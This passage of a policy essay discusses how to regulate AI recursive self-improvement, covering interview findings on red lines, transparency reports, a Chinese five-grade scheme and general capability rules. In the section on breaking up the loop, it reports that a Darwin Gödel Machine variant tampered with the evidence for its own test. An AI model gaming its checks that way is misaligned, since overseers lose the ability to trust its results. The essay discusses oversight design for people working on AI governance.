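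One interviewee, a researcher at a leading company, thought it would be a nightmare to verify that companies were obeying red lines, and some thought enforcement would take authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Another pointed out that a red line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late. A former company researcher compared red lines to "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The comparison partly defends them, because a simple rule is harder for a company to argue its way around.

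Almost all the researchers favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Five clearly preferred them to fixed thresholds. Transparency lets people adjust to events nobody predicted, but somebody still has to decide what to do with the reports. Companies also have commercial reasons to hold back the most useful facts, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's evidence.

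The study covers the arguments well but is a poor guide to how common each view is. The sample was small and not random, one researcher developed the categories alone, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts. The conclusion that researchers were sceptical of red lines is also stronger than the even split reported earlier. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration at Anthropic, which may have changed some minds.

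### Grading the steps instead of drawing one line

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy organisation, began a project on the risks of recursive self-improvement in August 2026 with an $875,000 grant. Its announcement, *IST Launches Initiative for Managing the Risks from Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), names the Future of Life Institute as a partner, so the project is not neutral about whether self-improvement needs limits. Jackson asks in the first article of the series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

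Asking about configurations draws attention to what a system has permission to do, which an inspector can check more easily than its intelligence. A model might be safe when it suggests changes to an engineer but dangerous when it can start its own training runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on what it should look like.

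A Chinese commentary of July 2026 made a detailed proposal along these lines. Huxiu's *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026), an article whose title means "When AI begins to build itself", divides AI's part in research into five grades:

| Grade | What the AI does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary research assistance | No extra limits |
| 2 | Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
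| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes structures | Limits on resources, mandatory outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | Special licence, continuous audits |
| 5 | Full recursive self-improvement | No unsupervised development; international evaluation of all experiments |

An optimising compiler would fall into the first or second grade, so the objection from compilers is much weaker. The Darwin Gödel Machine falls into the third, because it proposed and made its own changes. Anthropic's research is harder to place, because Claude led only about a quarter of the work in August 2026 but collaborated on most of the rest. A company in that position would have a strong reason to count the AI's contribution in whichever way avoided needing a licence.

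The commentary also proposes breaking up the loop so that no single system could propose a change, carry it out and judge the result. People would control access to critical resources and approve every major change before deployment. This part of the plan does not depend on the grades. It would have prevented one variant of the Darwin Gödel Machine from tampering with the evidence for its own test, as it did. An inspector could check compliance by finding out which system has access to what.

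### The case for general rules

Lawmakers could avoid these definitions by regulating dangerous results, whatever produced them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous whether people or machines designed it. In 18 of Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers described automated AI research as a risk that amplifies all the others, and one said it "just speeds up other threat models". If so, a government that tests every powerful model for those other threats might not need a rule about self-improvement.

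General rules are also harder to evade. A company cannot avoid a test for dangerous capabilities by arguing that an engineer approved each step or that its agent merely optimised some code. General rules would also cover a model that became dangerous because the company bought more computers, which most thresholds for automated research would not cover.

The main reply is that general rules often apply at the wrong time. The leaders, for instance, called for tests before deployment, but a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models in-house if they were good at AI research. Such a company might build several generations of models without a mandatory test before it deployed one.

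Lawmakers could fix this by requiring tests before internal use as well. But tests take time to design, and in 17 of the interviews researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. If evaluators need six months to prepare a test for a new kind of danger and a company produces a new generation every two months, the test will be three generations behind when it is ready. That gap would close only if evaluators could prepare tests faster or the company had to wait.

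The Huxiu commentary makes a different complaint, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans start from a model's capabilities and the risk of catastrophe and do not regulate the separate steps of the self-improvement loop. Two models with the same test scores may need different rules if one is also allowed to edit the program that decides which changes to keep. Supporters of general rules could have evaluators check for that permission, but that check would itself be a rule about self-improvement.
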